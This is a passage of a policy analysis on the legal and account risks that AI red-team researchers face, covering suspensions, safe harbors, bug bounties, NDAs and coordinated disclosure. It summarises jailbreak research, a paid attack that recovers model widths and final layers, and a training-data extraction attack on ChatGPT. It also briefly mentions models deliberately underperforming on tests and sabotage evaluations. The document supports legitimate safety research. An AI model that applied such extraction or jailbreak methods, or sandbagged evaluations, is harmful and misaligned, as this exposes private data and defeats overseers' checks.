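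If a paper reports that 60% of prompts defeated a safeguard but prints none of them, nobody else can check whether the answers were dangerous or whether the authors graded them generously. Other developers can't run the prompts on their own models either. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, point out that a flaw exists whether or not anyone publishes it, and that published attacks teach other designers what to avoid. They also report that security researchers generally prefer to disclose in stages rather than all at once.

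Some researchers leave out the name of the company whose system they attacked. Papers that attack commercial antivirus products, for example, sometimes call them AV1, AV2 and so on. Customers reading such a paper can't tell whether they use a vulnerable product, and a later team can't check whether the vendor fixed it. Leaving out the name helps against a disparagement claim, because the company must show that readers would understand the statement to be about its product. It doesn't help much against a claim over the attack itself, since the company can compare the paper's methods with its own logs. Readers may also be able to identify the company if the paper gives the price per query and the size of the model's vocabulary.

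Authors can keep more of the scientific value by giving the full prompts to researchers who agree not to spread them, or by demonstrating the complete method on a model they run themselves. With the first option, other readers have to rely on a small group of researchers to check the result. The second lets anyone repeat the experiment on the substitute model, but readers still have to trust the reported result for the commercial system. Publishing everything after the company fixes the flaw avoids both problems, but by then nobody may be able to reproduce the attack on the live service.

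## Account suspensions and safe harbors

A company can close a researcher's account without going to court, proving a loss or showing that the researcher broke any law. Under its *Usage Policy*, Anthropic needs only to suspect a violation to warn a user, slow or limit their access, suspend them or ban them permanently. The current version took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms.

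Anthropic uses detection and monitoring to enforce the policy, including its ban on unauthorized jailbreaking. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it said that it used human reviewers and automated systems to find misuse, and that violations could lead to warnings, suspensions and bans. An automated monitor may have little besides the prompts to distinguish a tester from an abuser.

A suspended researcher loses access to the target and can't finish the experiment or check whether the company has fixed the flaw. A lab that uses the same account for other work loses access for that work too. Researchers who keep their prompts and the model's answers only on the company's website may also lose their records, unless they save copies as they go. Money is usually the smaller loss, but *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) reports that repeated suspensions without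 refunds soon cost one tester hundreds of dollars.

### Suspensions on record

In *On the Need for DMCA Exemptions for AI Red Teaming*, a statement written for the US Copyright Office, online safety researcher Tim Boucher described his own suspension. He writes that he found a reliable way to make a major image generator produce non-consensual nude images, which its terms prohibited. The company had no bug bounty, disclosure programme or private contact for such reports, so he published his findings online. Two weeks later, a journalist reproduced and reported the problem. The company immediately suspended Boucher's account without an explanation or a chance to appeal. A second journalist then found that the generator still had the flaw.

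Boucher doesn't name the company, and nobody else has told its side. He blames the news article for the suspension, and the timing supports him, but the company never gave him a reason. The company may not have noticed the earlier jailbreaks until the article drew attention to them. Either way, he lost his account for something he had made public two weeks earlier.

The artist Reid Southen, one of Longpre's 22 co-authors, had shown that the image generator Midjourney would reproduce copyrighted images. Midjourney suspended him repeatedly without warning or justification. It also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard for him to return. At the end of 2023, Midjourney warned in its terms that if a user's copyright infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find You". A researcher who generates a copy of a film still to prove that the model can do so might be infringing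 copyright, and so fall under this clause.

Longpre and colleagues also knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection, but gave no details because the researchers wanted to stay anonymous. They said Midjourney suspended the most people, and that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. Their evidence came from informal conversations among people who already did this kind of research. It shows that suspensions happened at four companies, but doesn't show how likely a new researcher is to be suspended.

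### Reasons and appeals

Longpre's team compared the policies of seven companies in early 2024. The table gives the team's ratings for legal protection and for how each company enforced its rules.

| Company | Safe harbor | Explained how it enforced its rules | Gave reasons to users | Offered an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Partial | Yes | No | Partial |
| Google | No | No | Partial | No |
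| Anthropic | Partial | Yes | No | No |
| Inflection | No | No | Partial | Partial |
| Meta | Partial | No | No | No |
| Midjourney | No | No | No | Partial |
| Cohere | Partial | No | No | No |

None of the seven companies told users exactly which prompt had broken which rule, so a researcher who wants to appeal has to guess what the company objected to.

Anthropic's entry in the last column is out of date, because the company now accepts appeals and publishes figures on them. According to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received about 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. It had banned 1.45 million accounts in the previous six months and 690,000 in the first half of 2025.

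The number of bans Anthropic reversed was about 11% of the number of appeals, so an appeal is worthwhile for someone banned by mistake. But the figures cover all users, including people in countries Anthropic doesn't serve, and the company doesn't report how many were researchers. A researcher who did jailbreak the model also can't claim that a filter misjudged them, so their appeal can succeed only if Anthropic is willing to make an exception for research.

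### Opening another account

Anthropic's policy forbids banned users from returning through a new or existing account, and forbids anyone else from giving them access. If Anthropic banned a student in the university group, a colleague who lent the student a login would also break the rules.

A ban may also strengthen a claim under the CFAA, as Facebook's letter did in *Power Ventures*. An automated email closing one account for an unspecified violation is much less explicit than that letter, and a researcher could argue that it didn't bar them from the service as a whole. That argument fails if the notice prohibits the person from returning. Someone who returns under a false name with a new payment card also gives the company evidence of deception.

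Boucher stopped his research because he believed that opening a second account to check whether the company had fixed the flaw could violate Section 1201. The Copyright Office later took the view that this isn't circumvention in itself, so he was probably wrong about Section 1201, but he was right that a second account could make his legal position worse.

### Automated blocks in 2026

Companies also block individual requests without closing the account. Anthropic's products include real-time filters, and the company acknowledges in its policy that "encountering a block does not by itself indicate a violation". People whose security work is repeatedly blocked can apply to its Cyber Verification Program for adjusted filters. OpenAI warned users of GPT-5.3-Codex that its monitoring might affect security professionals while the company adjusted it.

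The companies thus admit that their filters, including the one Anthropic added to Fable 5, interrupt legitimate work. There is much less evidence about how often automated systems suspend security researchers. Anthropic's count of banned accounts doesn't separate out those used for security work, and complaints online seldom include enough detail to check.

Restrictions are harder to deal with when users can't see them. When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it disclosed in a technical document that the models would identify requests about developing frontier language models and "limit effectiveness" without telling the user. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) recorded the outcry that followed. Anthropic apologized within days and told *Wired* that it would make the limits visible. The limits applied to people building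 language models rather than attacking them, but a hidden limit on security requests would be especially damaging to an attack study. Unlike a refusal, which a researcher can count, a deliberately worse answer may lead the researcher to report that the model lacks an ability it has.

New state laws might encourage companies to filter more strictly. In *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for security researchers, examined ten bills on advanced AI in seven states. Four had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. Disclose.io found that all ten regulate large developers, and that none creates an offence for researchers or contains a safe harbor for authorized security research that uses an AI model.

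Most of the bills require developers to plan for cyberattacks that involve their models. A Michigan bill covers any attack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", which doesn't distinguish a criminal from a tester hired by the system's owner. The thresholds are very high. Michigan's is more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, which no ordinary test comes near. But Disclose.io argues that a developer can't tell in advance which request might contribute to a disaster, and so restricts the underlying ability. The developer then has one more reason to refuse an ambiguous request, and little reason to ask whether the user has permission.

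Disclose.io labels this indirect effect an inference and notes that developers were refusing requests for help with hacking before anyone drafted the bills, so a researcher can't easily attribute a refusal today to a statute. Its analysis concerns people who use a model to test another system. The university group, which attacks the model itself, would be affected only if the same filters reacted to its queries. Connecticut's law is the best drafted of the ten on this point because it defines a cyberattack as access that is unauthorized or exceeds authorization. An authorized test is therefore not a cyberattack there, although the developer is still free to block it.

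### The 2024 proposal

A legal safe harbor is a company's promise not to sue good-faith researchers, and a technical safe harbor is a promise not to suspend or restrict their accounts. A company can offer either without the other. If it offers only a legal safe harbor, it can still ban researchers as soon as they begin an experiment.

Longpre's team proposed in March 2024 that AI companies make both promises. Many software companies had already made similar promises to security researchers, but those covered problems such as break-ins to other people's accounts. The new promises would cover any flaw, including every kind of output a company's own rules prohibit. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support, according to Stanford HAI.

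The team argued that the legal danger was real and gave a recent example. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI sought dismissal partly by alleging that the newspaper had hacked its product to obtain the evidence. A newspaper suing a company is not a typical researcher, but OpenAI had shown that it would describe unwelcome testing as hacking when doing so helped its case.

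In return for protection, researchers would have to obey the law and follow the company's disclosure policy, which normally means reporting a flaw privately and waiting for a set time before publishing it. They would also have to protect people's privacy and avoid harming users or disrupting the service, according to a summary published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The company would have to honour its promises even if the research embarrassed it.

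The most important condition in the proposal from Longpre's team is that good faith be judged by what the researcher did, and that researchers be able to defend their conduct in court if necessary. In 2024, Anthropic and Meta both reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith. A promise with that clause gives researchers little protection when they most need it, because a company angry enough to sue can also decide that the researcher acted in bad faith.

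Courts are too slow to resolve account suspensions, so the team suggested two other arrangements. In the first, a company would let universities, nonprofits or a public body approve researchers. Each organization would receive its own access keys and be responsible for any misuse. The University of Michigan already acted as this kind of intermediary for research on Meta's social media data.

In the other arrangement, researchers would register before they began. They would give their names, institution, account key, timetable and topics, including any topics that the company's rules forbid. If the monitoring system later flagged the account, the company would look up the registration and check three things:

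- whether the account belonged to a recognized research institution;
- whether the violations matched the registered topics and dates;
- whether there was evidence that the researcher had broken the disclosure policy, for example by publishing too early.

A company that still had doubts could suspend the account, but would have to explain why to the researcher's supervisor or institution. The researcher could then appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and get a decision in about 30 days. This would be much better than having no appeal, but a 30-day wait could make a student miss a conference deadline.

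After reading a draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbor in January 2024 to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre's team thought it was still unclear what those terms covered. Other companies did less. In a February 2025 policy brief for Stanford HAI, Klyman, Longpre and their co-authors repeated that none of the seven companies offered comprehensive protection. They noted that many leading developers had promised the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. The Federation of American Scientists published a proposal for congressional action that included bounties for AI flaws and protection for the people who expose them.

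### HackerOne's standard wording

Longpre and others followed up in 2025 with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which focuses on how outsiders should report flaws in general-purpose AI. HackerOne says its safe harbor for AI research follows recommendations from this paper and from the work of Klyman and colleagues, among others.

A company that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* treats good-faith AI research on its own systems as authorized. It promises to exempt the research, "on a limited basis", from any terms of service that would interfere with it. It also promises not to sue researchers or report them to anyone, even if they bypassed technical protections. If somebody else sues, the company will confirm on request that the work was done in good faith.

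The exemption from the terms of service removes the breach of contract that makes most attacks on commercial models risky. The word "authorized" may help even more under the CFAA, because a promise not to sue would not by itself stop a prosecutor from arguing that the access was unauthorized.

HackerOne defines AI research more broadly than security research. The AI definition covers the study of an "unintended outcome" as well as a flaw or vulnerability. Security research must be done "solely" for the permitted purposes to be protected, but the AI definition omits that word, which should reassure academics who also hope to publish their work.

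The statement is a good legal safe harbor but at most a partial technical one, because it does not explicitly promise to keep a researcher's account open. A company that exempts research from its terms has little basis for banning a researcher who breaks them, and a banned researcher could complain on those grounds. But an automated monitor may not apply the exemption, and the statement sets out no procedure for getting the account back.

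HackerOne's guidance to companies is stricter than the short statement that companies adopt. Under the guidance, a company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, and should not withdraw protection afterward. If the company and the researcher disagree, they should look to common practice in security research. The statement omits these rules, and neither document names anyone to settle the disagreement.

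### Reporting and FLARE-AI

A safe harbor usually protects only researchers who report what they find, so they need to be able to work out where to send a report. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. Many AI researchers they spoke to didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or what each channel was for. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. OpenAI's bug bounty form had seven fields, while the reporting form run by MITRE, a nonprofit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, had 53.

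The same flaw often affects several companies' models, but developers showed little sign of passing reports on to their competitors. A researcher who wanted to warn everyone had to fill in a different form for each company. The team therefore built FLARE-AI, an open-source form with six required questions that produces one report and can send it to many developers, security agencies and public databases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the organizations that helped develop it.

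FLARE-AI makes the duty to report easier to meet, but it provides no legal protection, and its creators write that safe harbors "remain essential". Sending one report to many companies can add a risk. Suppose the university group finds that five companies' models leak their width, and only two of the companies have a safe harbor for that kind of research. By reporting to all five, the group would reveal to the other three that it broke their terms. An anonymous report would avoid this, but a researcher can't easily claim a safe harbor while remaining anonymous.

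### What developers offer now

Anthropic offers a legal safe harbor for conventional security research. The terms of its public bug bounty, published on HackerOne in May 2026, cover flaws in its infrastructure and code but exclude jailbreaks and harmful content. Whether a researcher acted in good faith is at Anthropic's "sole determination", and the company promises only that it won't take legal action. The AI safe harbor field in the programme's HackerOne record is empty, which suggests that Anthropic hadn't adopted that safe harbor.

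Anthropic invites people to report jailbreaks by email. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) also welcomed these reports but excluded "adversarial testing of our models" from its scope. A user who finds a jailbreak by accident can report it safely, but a researcher who went looking for one without authorization would be reporting their own violation. Researchers can seek authorization by applying to Anthropic's separate model safety bounty, which is invitation-only and requires an NDA.

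OpenAI's documents on safe harbor are hard to reconcile. In the 2024 rules of its security bounty, OpenAI promised safe harbor for research on "model issues", though it didn't normally pay for such reports. The safety bounty it opened in March 2026 follows the same rules with some additions, according to SecurityWeek. If the rules still contain that promise, a researcher who jailbreaks ChatGPT and reports the result could cite it, but OpenAI could cite its ban on unsolicited safety testing and the safety bounty's exclusion of general jailbreaks. Researchers in OpenAI's private campaigns have a stronger claim to protection. OpenAI asks applicants to its biology bounty for their affiliation and experience, and those it accepts sign an NDA.

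Google's terms allow adversarial prompting only within its own testing programmes. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues found that Google divided prompt attacks into four categories and accepted three of them in its bounty for AI flaws. Reports of prohibited content went elsewhere. In 2024 Cohere allowed "intentional stress testing" by anyone who reported the results, but made no explicit legal promise. Meta's safe harbor at the time covered attempts to extract training data from Llama 2, at Meta's sole discretion.

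Researchers who look for conventional software flaws in the largest developers' systems are reasonably well protected from being sued by those developers. Researchers who study what a model can be made to say usually need an invitation to get the same protection. Neither Anthropic's terms nor HackerOne's standard safe harbor wording explicitly protects anyone's account from suspension.

### Hard cases

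Suppose a researcher is testing whether a medical chatbot has memorized its training data, and it prints a real patient's record. The company's promise not to sue doesn't stop the patient from suing. If the patient does, a company that has adopted HackerOne's statement will confirm that the research was in good faith, which is useful evidence but doesn't pay for a lawyer. The researcher could also lose the company's protection by continuing the test. HackerOne gives the "exfiltration of sensitive data" as an example of conduct that may not be in good faith, and Anthropic requires testers not to keep collected data and to report anything they accessed by accident. A researcher who stops after one record is much safer than one who collects a thousand to estimate how often the leak occurs, though the larger study would be far more informative.

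Companies also have a reason to prefer a safe harbor. HackerOne notes that some privacy laws treat authorized and unauthorized access differently, so clear authorization may help a company show that a researcher's test was not a reportable data breach.

A prosecutor may also bring charges over testing that the company allows. Longpre's team accepted that companies' promises cover civil claims and that only governments can offer protection from criminal charges, by statute or by a policy such as the Justice Department's. The company's consent should be a strong defence to a charge of unauthorized access, because the company decides who may use its computers, but it is irrelevant if the crime lies in the output. For example, tests of image generators can produce sexual images of children, which may be illegal to possess even as evidence. A researcher who attaches such an image to a bug report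 may commit another offence by sending it. FLARE-AI screens for this material at the start and directs the reporter to the proper authorities instead of accepting the report. Anthropic reports such material to the authorities when it detects it, and its safe harbor is subject to its own legal obligations, so a tester shouldn't expect the safe harbor to prevent a report.

Safe harbors written for security research don't cover bias research well. Anthropic's bounty terms wouldn't cover a study of whether Claude recommends lower salaries for women. HackerOne's AI safe harbor seems to cover it as an unintended outcome, but researchers must also use the results primarily to promote the security or safety of the system or of "those who use such AI system". When an employer runs a hiring model, the user is the employer, not the women the model marks down. A company could therefore argue that the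 study isn't protected, though one acting in the spirit of the statement wouldn't. Replacing "those who use" with "those affected by" would solve the problem.

Testers also sometimes exceed their permission. Suppose a bounty allows the university group to show that a model leaks its width, and the group goes on to recover the whole last layer. Adopting HackerOne's statement doesn't widen the scope of a company's programme, so the extra work is probably unprotected. Under HackerOne's guidance, the company couldn't withdraw protection from the in-scope work because of it. Under Anthropic's terms, the company could decide that the group had not made a good-faith effort to follow the policy, and the group could lose protection for all its work. HackerOne excludes extraction done to create a competing product, which the group isn't doing, but it also mentions sensitive data, which might well include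 a confidential matrix. Both companies invite researchers to ask before doing anything doubtful, and the group should ask before going beyond the width.

### Abusers who claim to be researchers

A legal safe harbor largely avoids a serious objection from companies, that people who want to misuse a model will claim to be researchers if researchers are allowed to break the rules. It protects only people who reported the flaw and avoided harm, and a judge or mediator can later examine what they did. A fraudster who used a jailbreak to write phishing emails and told nobody would not be protected. Longpre's team adopted this argument from an earlier Knight Institute proposal for research on social media.

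A technical safe harbor protects researchers' accounts from suspension. Reviewing conduct after the fact works less well here than for a legal safe harbor, because companies suspend accounts to stop harm before it happens. If someone uses a protected account to obtain instructions for making a pathogen, a review the following month comes too late. Even if the filters stay on, a user whose account can't be suspended can keep trying to get past them until something works.

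Researchers who test safeguards need the safeguards left on, so they need only an assurance that the company won't close their accounts when their tests trigger its filters. A company could give that assurance and still cap the number of attempts on the most dangerous topics, or require advance approval for those topics alone. A study of biological weapons calls for more caution than a study of biased salary advice or copied film stills.

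Companies can also tell testers apart from other users. Anthropic requires participants in its public bounty to open accounts with an email address issued by HackerOne and to label their requests with their HackerOne name. These requirements are meant to help Anthropic investigate reports, but a monitoring system could also use the label to send a flagged account to a human reviewer instead of suspending it. The label only identifies the tester, so the company would still need registration or a sponsor to judge whether the test was genuine.

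University approval would provide the sponsor, but a university that answers for every misuse of its keys has a reason to turn down its most adventurous researchers. Longpre's team also feared that companies would choose a handful of partners and leave out their critics, and suggested that the National AI Research Resource, a US government programme that shares computing power and data with researchers, help choose the partners. Independent testers would still have difficulty, because under the proposed registration scheme an account with no recognized institution behind it would fail the first check. Boucher and Southen, whose suspensions are the best documented, weren't working for a university.

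Nobody has yet measured how much misuse a technical safe harbor would allow, and Longpre's team acknowledged that the question needed more study. A company could find out cheaply by starting with a few hundred registered researchers working on less dangerous topics, then publishing how many of their accounts its monitors flagged and how many of those were abusive.

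## Permission, non-disclosure agreements and delay

Researchers who get a developer's consent before attacking its system avoid most of the risk that the developer will sue or ban them. In return, the developer decides who may test, and often chooses the research question and controls when the results appear.

### Routes to consent

OpenAI has run a permanent private bug bounty for biology since July, in addition to its public ones (OpenAI, 2026). Like Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, it pays for universal jailbreaks that get a model to answer a set of dangerous biological questions.

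OpenAI pays the outside testers in its red-team network, announced in 2023. Researcher access programmes, such as OpenAI's, give researchers free credit for queries. Some organizations instead negotiate a contract for a particular evaluation. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes such evaluations and includes extracts from the contracts.

| Route | Access | Payment | Who chooses the question | Publication |
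|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security bounty (2024 rules) | Products open to the public | $200 to $6,500 for most flaws, $20,000 at most | The researcher, within a published scope | When OpenAI authorizes it |
| OpenAI's biology bounty | The newest public models | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak | OpenAI | Under a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic's jailbreak bounty | Free access to a copy of its most advanced public model and filters | Up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak | Anthropic | Only with Anthropic's consent |
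| OpenAI's red-team network | Models before and after release | Pay for time spent | OpenAI | Usually under a non-disclosure agreement |
| OpenAI's researcher access programme | Public models | Free credit, valid for a year | The researcher, within OpenAI's usage policies | Under OpenAI's sharing and publication policy |
| Contracts with OpenAI | Unreleased models, sometimes with fewer safeguards | Money or credit, whatever the result | Largely the evaluator | After written approval |

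The researcher access programme leaves academics the most freedom, but receiving its credit doesn't mean OpenAI has consented to an attack. Recipients must still obey OpenAI's usage policies, which forbid unsolicited safety testing. The university group could use the credit to pay for ordinary queries, but it would need separate permission to extract a layer. OpenAI reviews applications every three months and may take another four weeks to deliver the credit, so someone who just misses a review could wait about four months.

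The jailbreak bounties pay well for successful attacks, which aren't always what a scientist wants to measure. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer all ten of OpenAI's biology and chemistry questions. A winning entry proves that such a prompt exists, but not how often a typical attacker would succeed. A researcher who tries 500 prompts without success has a useful result but probably won't be paid. The terms of Anthropic's bounty limit participants' free access to authorized red-teaming, so they can't use it for a side project.

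Only a negotiated contract is likely to give an outsider access to an unreleased model without its usual safeguards. OpenAI has also let some evaluators read a model's written reasoning, which can reveal that the model is deliberately underperforming on a test. Few university groups have the staff to negotiate such access. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) says it helped METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, negotiate agreements with four developers.

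METR accepts access and free queries from companies but no payment for its evaluations. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports up to September 2026, 12 of them done in partnership with companies. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which publish model weights that anyone can download and test without asking permission.

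### What counts as confidential

Most of these routes require a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that limits what a tester may reveal. The NDA's definition of confidential information largely determines whether the tester can write a paper.

The non-disclosure agreement in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* covers all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications." Completions are the model's answers, so participants can't publish what they asked, how the model responded or what they found.

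Participants in Anthropic's jailbreak bounty may say that the programme exists and that they took part, but they need the company's consent to reveal any jailbreak, "even resolved ones", or details of the filters and models they tested. Anthropic may use and publish whatever they submit, indefinitely and without further obligation to them, so it could write a paper about a jailbreak while the participant who found it still needed permission to disclose it.

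The contract extracts that OpenAI published treat the evaluator's own work product and the terms of the agreement as confidential. They allow non-commercial research publications, subject to OpenAI's approval. If OpenAI hasn't released a version of a model by the proposed publication date, that version counts as non-public and its outputs are also confidential.

This distinction matters most to an evaluator who tests several versions before a launch. Suppose an early version leaks personal data. The evaluator can discuss the released version much more easily than the early one, although comparing the two would show whether the developer had fixed the problem.

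One of the extracts exempts academic results from confidentiality if they come from a publicly available version of a model. The biology bounty's rules are stricter, and require participants who find a jailbreak in that same version to keep it secret.

Confidentiality can also restrict conversation inside a research group. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved may know which developer they are working with, and they refer to the project by a codename. This would be hard to copy in a university lab where students present unfinished work every week.

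### Review before publication

OpenAI says it reviews evaluators' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The contract language gives it broader power, because evaluators must submit their work for approval "in writing prior to any publication or disclosure" and the extracts don't list acceptable reasons for refusing.

When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. The two organizations had an informal understanding that the review was only for confidential information and intellectual property, and METR said it made no changes to its conclusions or tone as a result. But it warned that OpenAI "would have had the legal right to block us" from publishing conclusions that relied on non-public information, so it said nobody should treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

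Lucas Sato, who works at METR, listed what the organization had removed from its earlier report on GPT-5: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer passages of the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. Sato said none of the removals affected the conclusions.

Both accounts suggest that OpenAI made little use of its power. However, they come from an evaluator that depends on companies for access, and they concern only reports that were published. If a company blocked a report completely, the NDA could stop the evaluator from telling anyone.

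METR got better terms in 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* and agreed that they would have no right to approve the public report. The companies could still remove or anonymize their own non-public information. Each could also leave the project without the public finding out, as long as it had not yet approved any of that information for publication. METR showed them a draft a week before the planned publication date to give them notice rather than to ask for permission.

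The companies still had some influence over what METR wrote. METR said it needed good relationships with them and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its assessment. It also avoided inviting comparisons between companies, though many readers would have wanted them. An academic who wants access again has the same reason to be tactful.

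Secrecy does less damage when an independent reviewer can see what is withheld. METR (2026) read the unredacted version of an Anthropic report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work, and its public review covered both the argument and the redactions. Readers still couldn't see the redacted passages, but they no longer had to rely on Anthropic alone for the claim that those passages were unimportant.

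Evaluators may also want to keep their test questions from the developer, which could otherwise prepare a model for them. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google can't see the evaluator's prompts. It also reports that from January 2028 Illinois will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits and publish summaries. Those audits check compliance, so the law won't give an academic permission to try a new attack.

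### Duration and court orders

Under one of OpenAI's extracts, the duty of confidentiality ends two years after the information is disclosed, except for trade secrets, which the evaluator must protect for as long as they remain secret. The notice for OpenAI's red-team network warned that some projects "remain confidential for an indefinite period".

Under the exception, the university group might never be free to publish a model's width if the width is a trade secret. A count of successful jailbreaks is harder to call a trade secret, so the group could probably publish it after two years, though few people may still use the model by then.

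A company whose tester breaks an NDA will often want an injunction against publication. American courts normally grant one only if money couldn't make up for the harm. Many NDAs therefore include a clause in which the tester agrees that a breach would cause such harm. A judge can disregard the clause, but it weakens the tester's position. OpenAI's published contract extracts contain no such clause, though the full contracts may.

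### Coordinated disclosure

A researcher who hasn't signed an NDA can still agree to wait before publishing. Hall and colleagues distinguish full disclosure, in which the researcher publishes everything about an attack at once, from coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher first reports it privately and publishes after a delay that leaves time for a fix. They describe coordinated disclosure as best practice in computer security, where people still argue about how long the delay should be.

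Companies' rules differ on who decides when the delay ends. When OpenAI opened its security bounty in 2023, it forbade researchers to publish the flaws they submitted, TechTarget reported. By July 2024 the rules required researchers to wait for authorization to publish, which OpenAI aimed to give within 90 days of receiving a report. The rules didn't explicitly allow researchers to publish if OpenAI missed that target.

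Anthropic's disclosure policy sets no limit on how long publication can be delayed. Researchers must not reveal even that a flaw exists "until you have received prior written notice from us", and they could reasonably ask what happens if the notice never comes. The policy also says that Anthropic fully supports their right to publish, wants only to coordinate the timing, and will never try to stop them reporting similar flaws in other companies' services. Anthropic asks for any publication plans in the initial report, so researchers with a conference deadline can mention it there.

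Anthropic and OpenAI keep more control over disclosure when they find flaws in other people's software than they give outsiders who find flaws in their systems. Anthropic generally aims to share details after 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 days for others, or after a patch. OpenAI does "not commit to strict publication timelines" and may sometimes disclose a flaw without the software maker's consent. An outsider who applied Anthropic's 30-day rule to a flaw in Anthropic's systems would break the company's disclosure policy, unless it had given notice by then.

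### Model extraction with OpenAI's approval

Carlini and colleagues tested their extraction attack on five OpenAI models that were available on January 1, 2024. They chose those five because they could not get advance permission to test any other commercial models. Google's PaLM-2 was also vulnerable, but the paper reports no extraction results for it, even though nine of the 14 authors worked at Google DeepMind.

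| Model | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer | Published width |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | $1 | $4 | 1,024 |
| babbage | $2 | $12 | 2,048 |
| babbage-002 | $2 | $12 (estimate) | 1,536 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) | Withheld |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) | Withheld |

The costs of recovering the layer in the last three rows are estimates, because the team did not run that part of the attack, to protect the weights. The team published the first three widths because OpenAI had since retired those models, which made the numbers harmless. OpenAI asked the team not to publish the other two.

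In return, OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right and let the team check the matrices it recovered against the real ones. Researchers working without permission can't get this confirmation, so they have to test the method on open models and assume that it works equally well on a commercial one. But readers of the paper can't repeat the check, because the team deleted the data.

Before publication, the team told every vulnerable service it knew of and sent advance copies to others that might be affected. The attack was about ten times cheaper when a customer could use two optional features in the same query, so the paper suggested, among other defences, stopping customers from combining them. OpenAI and Google then added defences. Such measures can inconvenience honest customers, some of whom used the same features to control a model's output.

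The restrictions that came with approval seem to have done this study little harm. Because of them, the paper leaves out two numbers and a full extraction from the three newer models. The same restrictions would have done much more harm to a study comparing the architectures of current models, since the missing widths would have been its main result.

### Training-data extraction and a 90-day wait

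In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found a way to make ChatGPT reproduce text it had memorized from its training data. With $200 of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 examples, and they estimated that further queries would yield over ten times as many. The attack made the model produce memorized text about 150 times as often as in normal use.

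The researchers could confirm without OpenAI's help that the model had leaked training data. They collected nine terabytes of text from public training sets and searched it for matches with the model's output. This method misses any leaked text that isn't in those sets, so it probably undercounts the leak.

The researchers discovered the flaw on July 11, 2023, and reported it to OpenAI on August 30, 50 days later. Following normal practice in computer security, they then allowed 90 days before publishing, until November 28, 140 days after the discovery. They set the length of the wait themselves, so they could plan for the date, and OpenAI could not extend the wait by failing to reply.

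In early August, before OpenAI received the report, several other people had noticed the same odd behaviour, and at least one had posted about it on Twitter. Like Nasr's team at first, they didn't realize that the model was repeating its training data. Anyone could therefore learn the technique during the delay, while people whose personal details were in the data had no public warning that it could reveal them.

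The paper advised organizations not to train and deploy language models for privacy-sensitive uses without extreme safeguards. An organization planning such a system that autumn could have used this advice in September. The team could perhaps have issued a general warning earlier and withheld the method, though the warning might have helped others work it out.

### A nine-month timeline

Suppose the university group asks permission before testing whether a new model leaks part of its last layer. It writes to the developer on January 1. The company and the university's lawyers take four months to agree on the scope, the NDA and the right to publish. The group runs its test in May and June, reports the result on July 1 and waits three months for a fix. It can publish in October, nine months after its first letter, although the experiment took only two months.

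These figures are illustrative, and the four months could be much shorter or longer. The 2025 biology bounty took applications for three weeks and began testing the day after they closed. It could start that quickly because OpenAI had already written the terms and chosen the question. METR received its first version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on November 4, 2025, and published its report on November 19. It had worked with OpenAI since the GPT-4 evaluation of 2023, so the two didn't have to set up a new working relationship.

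The same group could publish in five months if it skipped the negotiation but still waited three months after reporting, or in two if it also skipped the wait. Asking permission therefore adds more delay than coordinated disclosure does. The group can use some of the negotiating time to build and check its method on an open model, but it can't collect data on the real target, which could change by May.

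Permission doesn't guarantee a stable version to test either. On November 11, OpenAI told METR that the version it had received on November 7 was final. The next day, OpenAI said a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally rerun the tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft two days later. An uninvited researcher might never have heard about the bug, so in this case working with OpenAI made the results more reliable as well as more rushed.

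### Whether secrecy protects users

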